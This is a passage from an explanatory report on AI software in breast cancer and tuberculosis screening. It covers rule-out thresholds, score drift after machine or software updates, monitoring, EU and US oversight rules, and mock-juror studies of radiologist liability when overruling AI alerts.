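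Most evidence on leaving examinations unread comes from applying the software to old cases and treating its dismissals as negative results. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) points out that in such a simulation the software can dismiss cancers that radiologists found but cannot detect ones they missed, so sensitivity can only stay the same or fall, while specificity can only stay the same or rise. Judging whether any gain in specificity justifies any loss in sensitivity again requires a value for C ÷ B.

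Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out when software that decides some cases without a radiologist is likely to be worth using. A rule-out device marks cases negative, and a rule-in device marks them positive. They prove that, for a given accuracy of the software and the radiologist, the result depends on how closely their scores agree. Rule-out works best when the scores agree closely for women with cancer and little for women without it. If both give low scores to the same cancers, the software dismisses only cancers the radiologist would have missed anyway. If they give high scores to different healthy women, the software removes many of the radiologist's false alarms. The reverse holds for rule-in, because the software is useful only when it catches cancers the radiologist would have missed.

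The researchers tested this on three sets of mammograms:

- **Emory, United States.** The test set had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The software was less accurate than the radiologists, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.85. At a threshold that dismissed half of the cancer-free images, the radiologists' sensitivity fell from 76.3% to 69.7% and their specificity rose from 76.8% to 88.2%.
- **Karolinska, Sweden.** The data came from 873 women with cancer and 7,850 without. The software was more accurate (0.91 against 0.85) and agreed more closely with the radiologist about the cancers. Dismissing half of the women without cancer raised specificity by 4 to 7 percentage points, depending on breast density, and lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 points.
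- **Radboud, Netherlands.** Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and the analysis used the reader with middling accuracy. Rule-out, rule-in and the two combined all improved on that radiologist, but none matched the software working alone.

At the prevalence in the Norwegian data, the Emory exchange would be worthwhile if one cancer is worth fewer than about 220 false-positive recalls. This overstates the software's benefit, because these radiologists called nearly a quarter of the cancer-free images abnormal, which left unusually many false alarms to remove. All three simulations also assume that radiologists would judge the remaining cases as before. Mastrianni and colleagues think this unlikely, since radiologists who know that the software has removed the safest cases may recall more of the rest.

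### A statistical limit on missed cancers

When few cancers are available for testing, a low miss rate may be due to chance. Shafie and colleagues account for this in TRUST, a method for training software to dismiss normal mammograms, by calculating an upper limit on the cancer rate among dismissed examinations at 99% confidence. For example, if 1,000 dismissed examinations contain no cancer, the true rate could be as high as about 0.46%.

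TRUST also uses the threshold in training. As the model's scores shift, the program recalculates the threshold at the start of each pass through the data, choosing the highest one that gives 95% confidence that no more than 1% of dismissed images show cancer. It then penalises the model for every cancer image that scores below that threshold or just above it. After training, the researchers used a fifth of the cases to choose a threshold that kept at least 98% of cancers, and tested it on the rest.

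| Test data | Dismissed by TRUST | Upper limit on cancer rate among dismissed | Dismissed with standard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland and Labrador (5,997 examinations, 149 cancers) | 19.7% | 0.70% | Missed the 98% target |
| RSNA, from the US and Australia (11,913 examinations, 486 cancers) | 14.3% | 1.06% | 7.0% |
| Trained on RSNA, tested on Newfoundland | 13.0% | 1.06% | Missed the 98% target |

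The first upper limit corresponds to one cancer among about 947 dismissed examinations. TRUST beat standard training in all three tests, even on the RSNA data, where its AUROC was slightly lower. Training for one region of the ROC curve can therefore help even when the overall ranking does not improve.

The guarantee limits the cancer rate among dismissed women, not the share of cancers missed, and whether that rate is low depends on the prevalence. Cancer was present in 2.5% of the Newfoundland examinations and 4.1% of the RSNA ones, far more than in ordinary screening. In a programme where 0.6% of women have cancer, dismissing everybody would satisfy a limit of 0.70%. A programme would therefore have to recalculate the limit on its own population and compare it with its own prevalence. The underlying model was also weak, with an AUROC of about 0.72. The commercial system in Norway could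 dismiss far more examinations at a similar or lower miss rate.

### Learning when to defer

The schemes above assume that a human should decide when the score is middling. Developers can instead use past cases to learn when the software tends to be right and when the clinician does, and assign each new case accordingly. CoDoC, an early example from 2023, used the software's confidence scores to decide whether to rely on the software or defer to a clinician.

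*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies the idea to scarring of the liver. Its radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and its model was better at diagnosing early scarring. A decision model divided the cases between them and reduced the number that radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0%. On the Obuchowski index, a version of the AUROC for diseases with several stages, the combined system scored 0.92 on data from the hospital that developed it and 0.87 and 0.86 on outside data. Like a fixed threshold, a deferral rule needs a value for each kind of error, because a radiologist may still be the better reader for cases where the software makes fewer but worse mistakes. The rule also depends on the skill of the radiologists whose past decisions it learned from, so a hospital with stronger or weaker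 radiologists would need to divide the cases differently.

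## Does a threshold keep working after it is installed?

A threshold suits the scores in the data used to choose it, but scores can shift after installation, for example when a programme buys new X-ray machines, a manufacturer updates its software, or different people start to attend. A threshold still set at 80 out of 100 then no longer has the same sensitivity and specificity.

### Why the same score stops meaning the same thing

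Suppose an update to a mammography machine makes its images sharper, and the AI system then scores every examination ten points higher. A threshold of 80 now flags every examination that would have scored above 70 before the update, but the AUROC stays the same, so a hospital that checked only that measure would find nothing wrong. Raising the threshold to 90 would restore the old operating point exactly. Real shifts are usually less uniform. If the update lowered the scores of cancers but not those of healthy breasts, no threshold could restore the old performance.

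De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found a shift of this kind when they ran a commercial AI system on three years of mammograms from one British region, in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer*. After a software upgrade on the mammography machines, the share of women the AI would have recalled roughly tripled. Calibrating the threshold cut that share from about 48% to 13.0%. De Vries and colleagues calculated that, with a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, the AI would have recalled 277 of 303 women with screen-detected cancers and 47 of 138 with interval cancers. The GEMINI study of AI in breast screening, by contrast, used a threshold that its researchers had not recalibrated.

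A change in the people tested can alter specificity as well as the PPV. If more of the healthy people have something that resembles the disease, specificity falls. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays, includes an example from South Africa. With the threshold set at a score of 0.5, one product had a specificity of 87.3% among people who had never had tuberculosis and 37.3% among those who had, probably because old scars look like active disease. On those figures, overall specificity would be 82% if one in ten healthy people had previously had tuberculosis and 71% if one in three had.

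Large shifts do not always occur. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated replacing one of two readers with AI on 275,900 mammograms. For every make of machine, double reading with AI was at least non-inferior to the original double reading on every measure. But a second reader and arbitration can overrule some of the AI's extra flags, so the result is weaker evidence about the threshold than about the whole process.

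### Two London services with an old threshold

In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations from five UK services, then ran it for about two months at two London services. In London, the software scored each new mammogram without influencing any decision, so a badly placed threshold could not harm anyone. The team had set the starting threshold using mammograms from about 2016, and the London phase began in late 2023.

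Nobody knew yet which of the women had cancer, so the researchers monitored the AI's recall rate, the share of women it would have recalled. They wanted this rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's, and the predicted number of arbitrations to stay below two and a half times the number without AI. After about two weeks, the AI's recall rate was far too high at both services. The team used the scores collected so far to choose a higher threshold and began a new period of monitoring.

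| | AI recall rate, first threshold | First reader, same period | AI recall rate, second threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

Service 1 ended exactly at the limit, but service 2 remained 5.3 points above the first reader. Chance is unlikely to explain service 2's result. If the team was aiming for about 7.3% there, samples of 2,320 examinations before the change and 3,726 after it would rarely produce 10%. Either the scores kept shifting or the team raised the threshold less than its rule required.

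The software ranked the mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both phases when scored breast by breast. The researchers suspect that newer mammography machines affected how the threshold performed. In the older data, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on one recent model and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. The human readers had also become more specific since 2016, especially at service 2, which made the limit harder for the AI to meet.

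The weekly figures varied a great deal. Service 1 contributed about 400 examinations a week. If the AI's true recall rate is 6.7%, it will flag about 27 of them on average, but the weekly count will usually vary by chance between 17 and 37, or 4% to 9%. A jump to 11.3% would show up within a week or two, but a rise to 8% could go unnoticed for months.

Changes in who attends add to the noise. In the older data, the first reader recalled 11.8% of women at their first screen and about 4.5% at later ones (calculated from the study's totals). For the AI, the figures were 7.1% and about 6.4%. A week with many first-time attenders therefore raises the human rate much more than the AI's, which narrows the gap between them and makes the AI seem to have improved when it has not.

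### Three mammography machines in one Swiss programme

A programme that uses several kinds of machine can have this problem from the first day. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial system on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The manufacturer had licensed the system for all three machines in use. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and the median was 10 on the Siemens machine, 8 on the GE and 3 on the Philips. The difference persisted after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women.

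The researchers used Youden's index to choose one threshold for all the machines, which was 23, and then a separate threshold for each machine.

| Machine | Flagged at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Screen-detected cancers flagged: at 23, then at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 37 | 12.9% | 60, then 58 (of 62) |
| GE | 22.7% | 30 | 17.2% | 18, then 18 (of 20) |
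| Philips | 5.0% | 16 | 8.4% | 21, then 25 (of 33) |
| All | 18.6% | – | 12.7% | 99, then 101 (of 115) |

Setting a separate threshold for each machine cut the flagged cases by nearly a third without lowering the total number of cancers found. The single threshold had been too low for the Siemens machine, where raising it removed about 1,250 flags but lost two of the cancers found before, and too high for the Philips machine, where lowering it added about 200 flags and found four more cancers. These are small numbers of cancers, and Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same examinations, so the gain would probably be smaller on new ones.

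Even the lower figure of 12.7% would be a heavy load, because radiologists in the programme currently discuss 6.3% of examinations at a consensus conference, and sending every AI-flagged case there would at least double that. The load is high partly because Youden's index, at this programme's cancer rate of 0.57%, gives finding one cancer the same weight as avoiding about 173 false flags. A programme that used a ratio of 50 instead would set higher thresholds on every machine and discuss fewer cases.

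No threshold made the software perform well on the Philips machine. Even with a threshold set for that machine, it flagged 77.1% of cancers, including those diagnosed within a year of a negative screen, compared with 94.3% for double reading. The researchers suspect that the manufacturer trained the software on too few images from that machine, and suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on such machines.

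Separate thresholds also make the scores harder to interpret. A score of 25 is above the threshold on the Philips machine and below it on the other two, and the same radiologist may read images from all three in one session. The median score for a screen-detected cancer was 75 on the Siemens machine and 28 on the Philips, so a radiologist used to Siemens scores could dismiss a Philips cancer because its score looks low. Blum and colleagues accept that a single threshold may be more practical for these reasons, and suggest that programmes could standardise their machines instead.

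### A software update in tuberculosis screening

The clearest example of an AI update moving the operating point is a chest X-ray case cited by Chen and colleagues, in which keeping the old threshold after an update cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) made the original comparison in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, running two versions of the same product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tested positive for tuberculosis on a molecular sputum test.

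The newer version ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.76, but it also gave higher scores. The median rose from 0.35 to 0.61.

| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 253 | 1,315 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 270 | 1,868 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 253 | 1,380 |

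At the old threshold, the new version would have found 17 more people with tuberculosis and sent 553 more people without it for a sputum test, or about 33 for each extra case. The number of laboratory tests would have risen by 36%. Some programmes would accept that trade-off, but after the update it would have taken effect without their choosing it. Moving the threshold to 0.480 restored the intended sensitivity.

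At that setting, the new version was no better than the old one. Its small loss of specificity could be due to chance, and its better ranking came mostly at thresholds too high for screening, where the software finds only 25% to 75% of cases. The specificities are also lower than an ordinary screening programme would see, because the sample contained only people who had had a sputum test, most of them after a radiologist had judged their X-ray abnormal.

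### Refitting the threshold or realigning the scores

The most direct remedy is to collect local examinations with known outcomes and choose the threshold again. According to Codlin and colleagues, a World Health Organization unit recommends that tuberculosis programmes screen without the software until they have enough confirmed cases to choose a threshold. Programmes can also start with a provisional threshold and adjust it as results arrive, much as the London team did. Both approaches take work, and a programme may have to repeat it after every software update.

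*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't require waiting for outcomes. It converts scores from a new machine to the scale of the machine on which the developers chose the threshold, so the threshold can stay the same. The method uses a reference set of scores from that original machine. For each new score, the program works out what share of the new machine's scores are lower, then substitutes the reference score with the same share below it. If 40 is higher than 97% of scores on the new machine, and 62 is higher than 97% of those in the reference set, then 40 becomes 62.

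The researchers tested this on mammograms from three makes of scanner that their model had not seen in training. On one, the threshold suited the scanner so poorly that Youden's index was only 0.30, and realignment raised it to 0.65. On the other two, the index hardly changed, because the shift had moved sensitivity and specificity by about the same amount in opposite directions. Realignment still restored the intended balance between them. About 250 examinations from the new scanner were enough for realignment, and many screening sites can collect that many within days.

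Realignment has an advantage over separate thresholds in a programme like the Swiss one, because a score of 62 then means roughly the same thing whichever machine took the image. However, it cannot improve the ranking. The Philips scores would be distributed like the Siemens scores, but the software would still confuse more cancers with healthy breasts on the Philips images.

The method also assumes that the proportion of people with the disease is the same at both sites. It forces the new site to flag the same share of examinations as the reference site, whatever the reason for the difference in scores. Suppose a system flags 6% of examinations in a screening programme where 0.8% of women have cancer, with 90% sensitivity. A clinic for women with symptoms, 5% of whom have cancer, then installs it on identical machines. The original threshold would flag about 9.5% of these women because more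 of them have cancer, but realignment would cut this to 6%. If the scores of women with and without cancer each follow a bell curve of the same width, sensitivity would fall to about 80%, and the system would miss five more of every 50 cancers.

The error is small between screening programmes. A rise in prevalence from 0.8% to 1.2% would lower sensitivity by less than one percentage point on the same assumptions. A site that knows its own prevalence can also resample the reference set to match. Roschewitz and colleagues advise against automatic correction when the cause of a shift is unclear, and suggest waiting a few days so that someone can check whether the patients have changed.

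### Separate thresholds for different groups of people

The same score from the same machine can also mean a different chance of disease for different people. In *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds for chest x-ray-based tuberculosis*, Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025) screened 52,835 people in Uganda and found tuberculosis in 1.2% of the men and 0.3% of the women. People over 40 had more X-ray abnormalities from other causes. The researchers set each group's threshold at the score where about 2% of people would test positive, so that a programme would do about 50 sputum tests to find each case among people at the threshold. This is the decision rule with the same threshold probability for everyone. The resulting score thresholds were 0.47 for younger men, 0.53 for older men, 0.52 for younger women and 0.89 for older women.

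At the same specificity, separate thresholds found slightly more cases (76.9%) than a single threshold of 0.65 (75.0%). When the researchers instead set the thresholds at a 1% chance of a positive test, the gain was 1.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. They had not tested people with scores below 0.1, so all these sensitivities depend on an assumption about how many of those people had tuberculosis, though the gain was similar under several assumptions.

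Separate thresholds can also widen differences in who goes undiagnosed. Among the people who tested positive in Sung and colleagues' data, a single threshold of 0.6 would have flagged about 83% of men and 80% of women. Thresholds of 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, close to those the 2% rule gives when the groups differ only by sex, would have flagged 87% of men and 75% of women. The separate thresholds would have caught slightly more cases in total but missed more of the women with tuberculosis. A programme generally cannot have both the most cases per test and similar sensitivity in each group, so it would have to choose.

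Chen and colleagues add that age, sex, HIV and past illness overlap, so a threshold set for one characteristic may be correcting for another. They also say that separate thresholds for each characteristic are hard to manage, and they think a single, locally calibrated threshold is the simplest to explain and monitor. In one analysis they cite, a statistical model that combined the score with several characteristics raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity, but no one has yet tested the model on outside data with its settings fixed.

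Changing the threshold is the wrong remedy for some groups. Advanced HIV can make tuberculosis hard to see on an X-ray, so Chen and colleagues argue that a low score should never delay other tests in these patients. For people with old lung scars, raising the threshold would avoid false alarms but miss some relapses. Comparing the new X-ray with an earlier one may work better.

The case for giving different groups different thresholds is weaker in breast screening. Kelly and colleagues found no consistent pattern of worse performance by age, ethnicity, deprivation or breast density. But some groups were too small to judge. Women of mixed ethnicity, for example, had only 21 cancers between them, too few to show whether they need a different threshold or what it should be.

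### How soon monitoring can detect a problem

A programme can monitor the share of examinations flagged, or the whole distribution of scores, from the first day. A large shift becomes visible within weeks, as in the London figures. But these measures mainly track false alarms. Fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer, so if the software stopped flagging any cancers but was otherwise unchanged, its recall rate would fall by less than one percentage point.

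Measuring sensitivity takes far longer because it depends on the number of cancers. To estimate a sensitivity s to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, a programme needs this many:

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) ÷ 0.05²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% even to within five percentage points requires about 138 cancers. The London services found cancer in 0.79% of women, so each would need about 17,500 examinations. At the pace of the study, that would take service 2 about six months and service 1 nearly a year. Checking each ethnic or age group separately would take several times as long. Kelly and colleagues recommend 150 to 200 cancers per group and say this takes 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at the cancer rate in their own deployment it would take 19,000 to 25,000.

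Sensitivity measured this early is also too high, because it counts only cancers found at screening. In the older UK data, the AI flagged 91.3% of those cancers, but 54.1% of all cancers diagnosed within 39 months. British women attend screening every three years, so a programme that waits for the fuller figure will probably have changed its machines or software by then.

A programme can check a new AI version faster by running it on a stored test set. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* describes a study that ran two versions of one product on test sets with a high proportion of cancers, taken from a quality-assurance scheme for human readers. Running a set with 140 cancers takes an afternoon and gives about as much information on sensitivity as service 1 would gather in a year. It can't be used to check the effect of a new scanner, because the stored images came from older ones.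 Chen and colleagues recommend running the new version silently beside the old one on the same patients, with the option of switching back. Differences in who attends then affect both versions equally. Codlin and colleagues doubt that tuberculosis programmes will run two versions at once.

Monitoring becomes harder once the AI affects who gets tested. In the London study, two people read every mammogram, so they could still find a cancer that the AI missed. If the software decides which examinations go unread, or who gives a sputum sample, its misses won't appear in the early statistics. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend testing a random sample of people with low scores. In breast screening, that sample would have to be large, because so few people with low-scoring mammograms have cancer.

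## What does it mean that the radiologist has the final say?

The usual safeguard against a badly set threshold is that a radiologist, not the software, makes the final decision. That authority includes a legal duty to interpret the examination and sign the report, and the radiologist may have to answer in court if the decision proves wrong. It also requires the practical power to disagree with an alert, which takes time and a workflow that lets the disagreement stand.

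A radiologist can have some parts of the final say without the others. A radiologist with too little time to check the alerts still signs the reports and can be sued. In the Norwegian trial, a mammogram with an AI score above 9.8 goes to the consensus meeting even if a reader considers it normal, so that reader cannot dismiss the score alone.

### The rules in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, a category that covers much medical AI. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the rule on human oversight, requires manufacturers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stop them. Those people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

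Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to the risk and to how independently the system works. It does not require a person to look at every examination, and its wording alone does not settle whether software may dismiss a mammogram unread. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it generally requires two people to confirm a result. There is no similar rule for medicine, so the double reading of mammograms in Europe is based on screening guidelines.

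None of this binds medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets a date of 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under existing product-safety laws. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among the products those laws cover. The original Act would have applied in full by August 2027. Systems already on the market in August 2028 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so the exemption may depend heavily on which software updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those for public screening programmes, must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Commission can also limit individual requirements where product law already gives equal protection.

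American rules put a named doctor in charge of each mammogram. The federal regulation *§ 900.12 Quality standards* (eCFR) requires physicians who interpret mammograms to hold a state licence and meet other qualifications. Every report must name the interpreting physician, according to UCLA Health's *Regulations and Standards*, so software cannot issue one by itself.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classes radiology software by purpose, and its *Product Classification* describes triage software as identifying or prioritising urgent images for clinicians to review. The full regulation, reproduced on the legal site FindLaw, adds that this software neither removes cases from the reading queue nor marks a location on the image. An alert about bleeding can therefore move a brain scan up the queue, but a scan without an alert stays in the queue. Because the software doesn't mark the suspected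 bleed, a radiologist must search the whole scan before dismissing the alert.

Diagnostic software for cancer has its own class, which the eCFR's *§ 892.2060 Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* defines as "intended to aid" in judging lesions that someone has already identified. A July 2026 list of classes from CustomsMobile includes another for software that combines detection and diagnosis. Most of the computer-aided devices that the FDA has authorised support a clinician's decision and are not primary diagnostic tools, according to *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists.

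In the United Kingdom, AI in breast screening has remained limited to research. PHE Screening's *Advice for NHS breast screening services on the use of AI* (2021) told services to use it only in studies "until we know it works". The UK National Screening Committee (UK NSC), which advises on changes to screening programmes, then commissioned a review. The UK NSC's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* (2021) concluded that the evidence was too weak and too scarce to recommend AI for classifying mammograms. One reason it gave was that nobody knew how human readers would behave when working with AI.

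EDITH, a large British trial, is designed to fill that gap. Its *Participant Information Sheet* (2026) describes plans to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, in three groups. In the first group, two experts read each mammogram without AI. In the second, an expert reads the images, and the AI then checks for missed cancers. In the third, the AI scores each mammogram, then one expert reads those with low scores and two read those with high scores. The sheet promises that a human will look at every image and that at least two will make the final decisions about cancer. The second promise presumably applies to recalls, because a single expert may pass a low-scoring mammogram as normal.

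None of these rules expressly allows a screening mammogram to go unread by a human. The closest thing to an exception is a Spanish trial in which low-risk cases could go unread.

### What radiologists and patients want

In its 2025 recommendations (Schiaffino and colleagues), the European Society of Breast Imaging calls AI an optional aid. It wants radiologists to be free to accept or overrule AI findings without explaining why in the report, because no one has yet shown that AI improves long-term outcomes. The society also thinks AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, which would leave the remaining reader with more of the responsibility. In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists' 2024 guidance calls for more research into how AI affects readers' decisions, according to *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*.

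Radiologists disagree about who should be legally responsible when an AI system causes harm. In a survey by the European Society of Radiology, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take responsibility, and another 41% preferred to share it with the manufacturer.

Some readers also doubt the software is good enough to work alone. Health Imaging's *AI 'not safe' to be implemented as a solo reader* reports on a commercial system that ran silently beside human readers at 14 British sites. Experts at one site judged it not accurate enough for the national programme. Radiologists have also complained about false alarms. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of radiologists who used an alert for brain bleeds in their daily work. Neuroradiologists were more likely than their colleagues to say that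 the time spent on false positives outweighed the tool's benefits, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they had made.

Evidence on what patients want is thinner. EDITH may provide some, since women can refuse AI and the researchers invite those who do to explain why. The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*, also lists monitoring women who opt out as an aim. A low refusal rate would be weak evidence of support, because refusing takes action and some women will not have read the leaflet. It also would not show whether women would accept a mammogram that no human reads, since EDITH does not offer that option.

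### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overrules AI

Malpractice cases take years and most end in private settlements, so researchers have used invented cases to test the effect of AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a chest cancer and was being sued by the patient or the patient's family. They then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

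The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of five versions of the story. In one, there was no AI. In the others, the AI had either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the plaintiff:

| Version of the story | Brain bleed (652 participants) | Cancer (682 participants) |
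|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the radiologist overruled a correct alert, verdicts against the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong gave little protection, because those verdicts were close to the ones without AI.

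Telling jurors how often the alerts were false removed the penalty in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case it lowered the plaintiff's share by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 people in each group. The evidence that telling jurors the error rates protects a radiologist who overrules an alert is therefore strong in the brain-bleed case but weak in the cancer case. The researchers suggest that participants may have seen the two diseases and their outcomes as differing in severity.

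Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more sympathetic to the radiologist when they learn that AI makes mistakes. That fits the figure for false alerts better than the one for negative results. An AI whose negative results are wrong only 1% of the time sounds very reliable, so jurors may have reasoned that any bleed it missed must have been hard to see. If so, the statistic could mislead them, because where 1% of scans show a bleed, software that never raised an alert would have the same error rate.

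The 50% figure is lower than the rate in the Norwegian breast screening data, where 83% of flags were false when the software flagged the top 3% of examinations. Jurors might forgive an override more readily if they heard the 83% figure, but the experiment did not vary the rate.

The same group then tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. Half read that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the alert. The rest read that the radiologist had looked both before and after the alert. The abstract, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff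 when the radiologist had looked once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist had looked twice.

Jurors may have valued the extra effort, or the fact that the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The study can't separate these explanations, which have different implications for hospitals. If effort matters, a hospital could ask for a second look at flagged scans only. If an independent opinion matters, the radiologist must read every scan before seeing the AI's result, which rules out using that result to save time on the first reading. The participants also read about one person looking twice rather than double reading, so the study doesn't show how jurors would react if two radiologists had separately overruled the alert. That question is more relevant to European screening.

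These were short written stories, without witnesses or lawyers arguing over the scan. AJMC (2026), the news service of a journal on managed care, adds that the second look may not help a radiologist when the AI also missed the abnormality.

### Fear of blame and false-positive recalls

Many breast radiologists fear being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey by the Society of Breast Imaging, an American professional body, in which over 52% named this fear as a source of stress. The lawsuits they fear are mostly about missed disease. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an article on Britain and Ireland, cites a review in which claimants blamed radiology first in almost a third of medical claims over 11 years, and most of those claims concerned a tumour that doctors had allegedly missed or diagnosed late.

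The decision rule for setting thresholds shows how this could produce extra recalls. Let C again be the harm of a false-positive recall and B the benefit of finding a cancer, and suppose that missing a cancer the AI flagged would also cost the radiologist L, in damages, reputation and worry. From the radiologist's point of view, recalling a flagged woman is worthwhile when:

p > C ÷ (C + B + L)

If finding a cancer is worth 30 false-positive recalls, the threshold without L is 3.2%. If L is worth another 30, the threshold falls to 1.6%. A radiologist who then recalls women with a 2% probability of cancer causes 49 false-positive recalls for each cancer found, although the programme would accept only 30. Because L applies only to flagged cases, the radiologist would also recall some flagged women but not unflagged women with the same risk.

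Baird makes the same point in Penn State's account of the second experiment. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI and is wrong will have that used against them, so it is safer to agree. Patients then face anxiety and further tests, and everyone pays for the additional care.

However, the experiments measured what jurors think, not what radiologists do. Radiologists may also follow a false alert because they trust it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, wrong alerts raised radiologists' false positives from 51.4% to between 80.5% and 86.0%. If recalls rise after a hospital installs AI, the increase alone will not show whether fear of being sued or trust in the AI caused it, and legal protection would help only with the fear.

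Record-keeping probably matters too. Some institutions store the AI's marks permanently with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* notes, so a lawyer can later find an alert that the radiologist dismissed. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends that radiologists be free to overrule AI without giving a reason. This saves time but leaves them with no written explanation to show a court.

### Does final authority give real control?

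The main argument for keeping the decision with the radiologist is that software can fail in ways its developers did not expect. In the London study, the badly placed threshold harmed no one because human readers made every decision. A radiologist can also consider symptoms, medical history and other facts the software may not have. And a patient who is harmed can hold a licensed professional to account.

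These advantages depend on the radiologist forming a separate judgement. If radiologists follow the alerts without doing so, their signature adds little protection. Having the final say also protects better against false alerts than against missed disease. A radiologist can dismiss a flag after looking at the image, but cannot correct the software if it has removed the image from the worklist.

Critics reply that final authority can leave radiologists blamed for other people's choices. The hospital or the manufacturer usually sets the threshold, and a lower threshold exposes radiologists to more lawsuits even if they read just as carefully. In the Norwegian data, flagging the top 10% of examinations instead of the top 3% would have doubled the number of flagged interval cancers. Radiologists had passed most of these mammograms as normal, so roughly twice as many women could later point to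 an alert that a doctor had overruled. Many of those alerts would not have helped a careful reader, because in most of the flagged interval cancers that Koch and colleagues reviewed, the AI had marked the wrong place or the cancer was too faint to act on.

The law has still tended to leave responsibility with the doctor. The 2020 article on Britain and Ireland found courts reluctant to hold developers liable for AI in healthcare, and it linked liability to whoever makes the final decision.

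European rules on oversight may not solve this. TechDispatch's *Human oversight* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data-protection supervisor, lists common but mistaken assumptions about people who supervise machines, including that they have the authority to decide and that they have a workable way to override the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the duty to make users aware of automation bias as hard to enforce. A warning in a manual also does little for a radiologist who has a hundred flagged scans to clear before the end of a shift. The paper argues that the Act concentrates on manufacturers and neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

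Someone can accept much of this and still want the radiologist to keep the final say. A hospital can tell radiologists what share of flags are false at its chosen threshold, give them time to check, and have them record an opinion before they see the AI's result. EDITH will try AI both before and after the human reading, so it should show how the order affects recalls and cancers found, though not court verdicts. Sharing liability with the manufacturer, as many European radiologists prefer, would also give the company a financial reason to care where customers set the threshold. The company might then recommend a low one, since a missed cancer is more likely to lead to a claim than a false alarm is.

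A more radical proposal is to rely less on the individual. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes the researcher Ben Green's suggestion that institutions justify and evaluate an AI system, and submit it to democratic review, before anyone uses it. In screening, such a review could examine the threshold, the staffing and the expected number of false recalls, none of which a radiologist can change while reading a mammogram. Someone would still have to decide about each woman the software flagged.

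## Do radiologists overrule the false alarms and keep the true ones?

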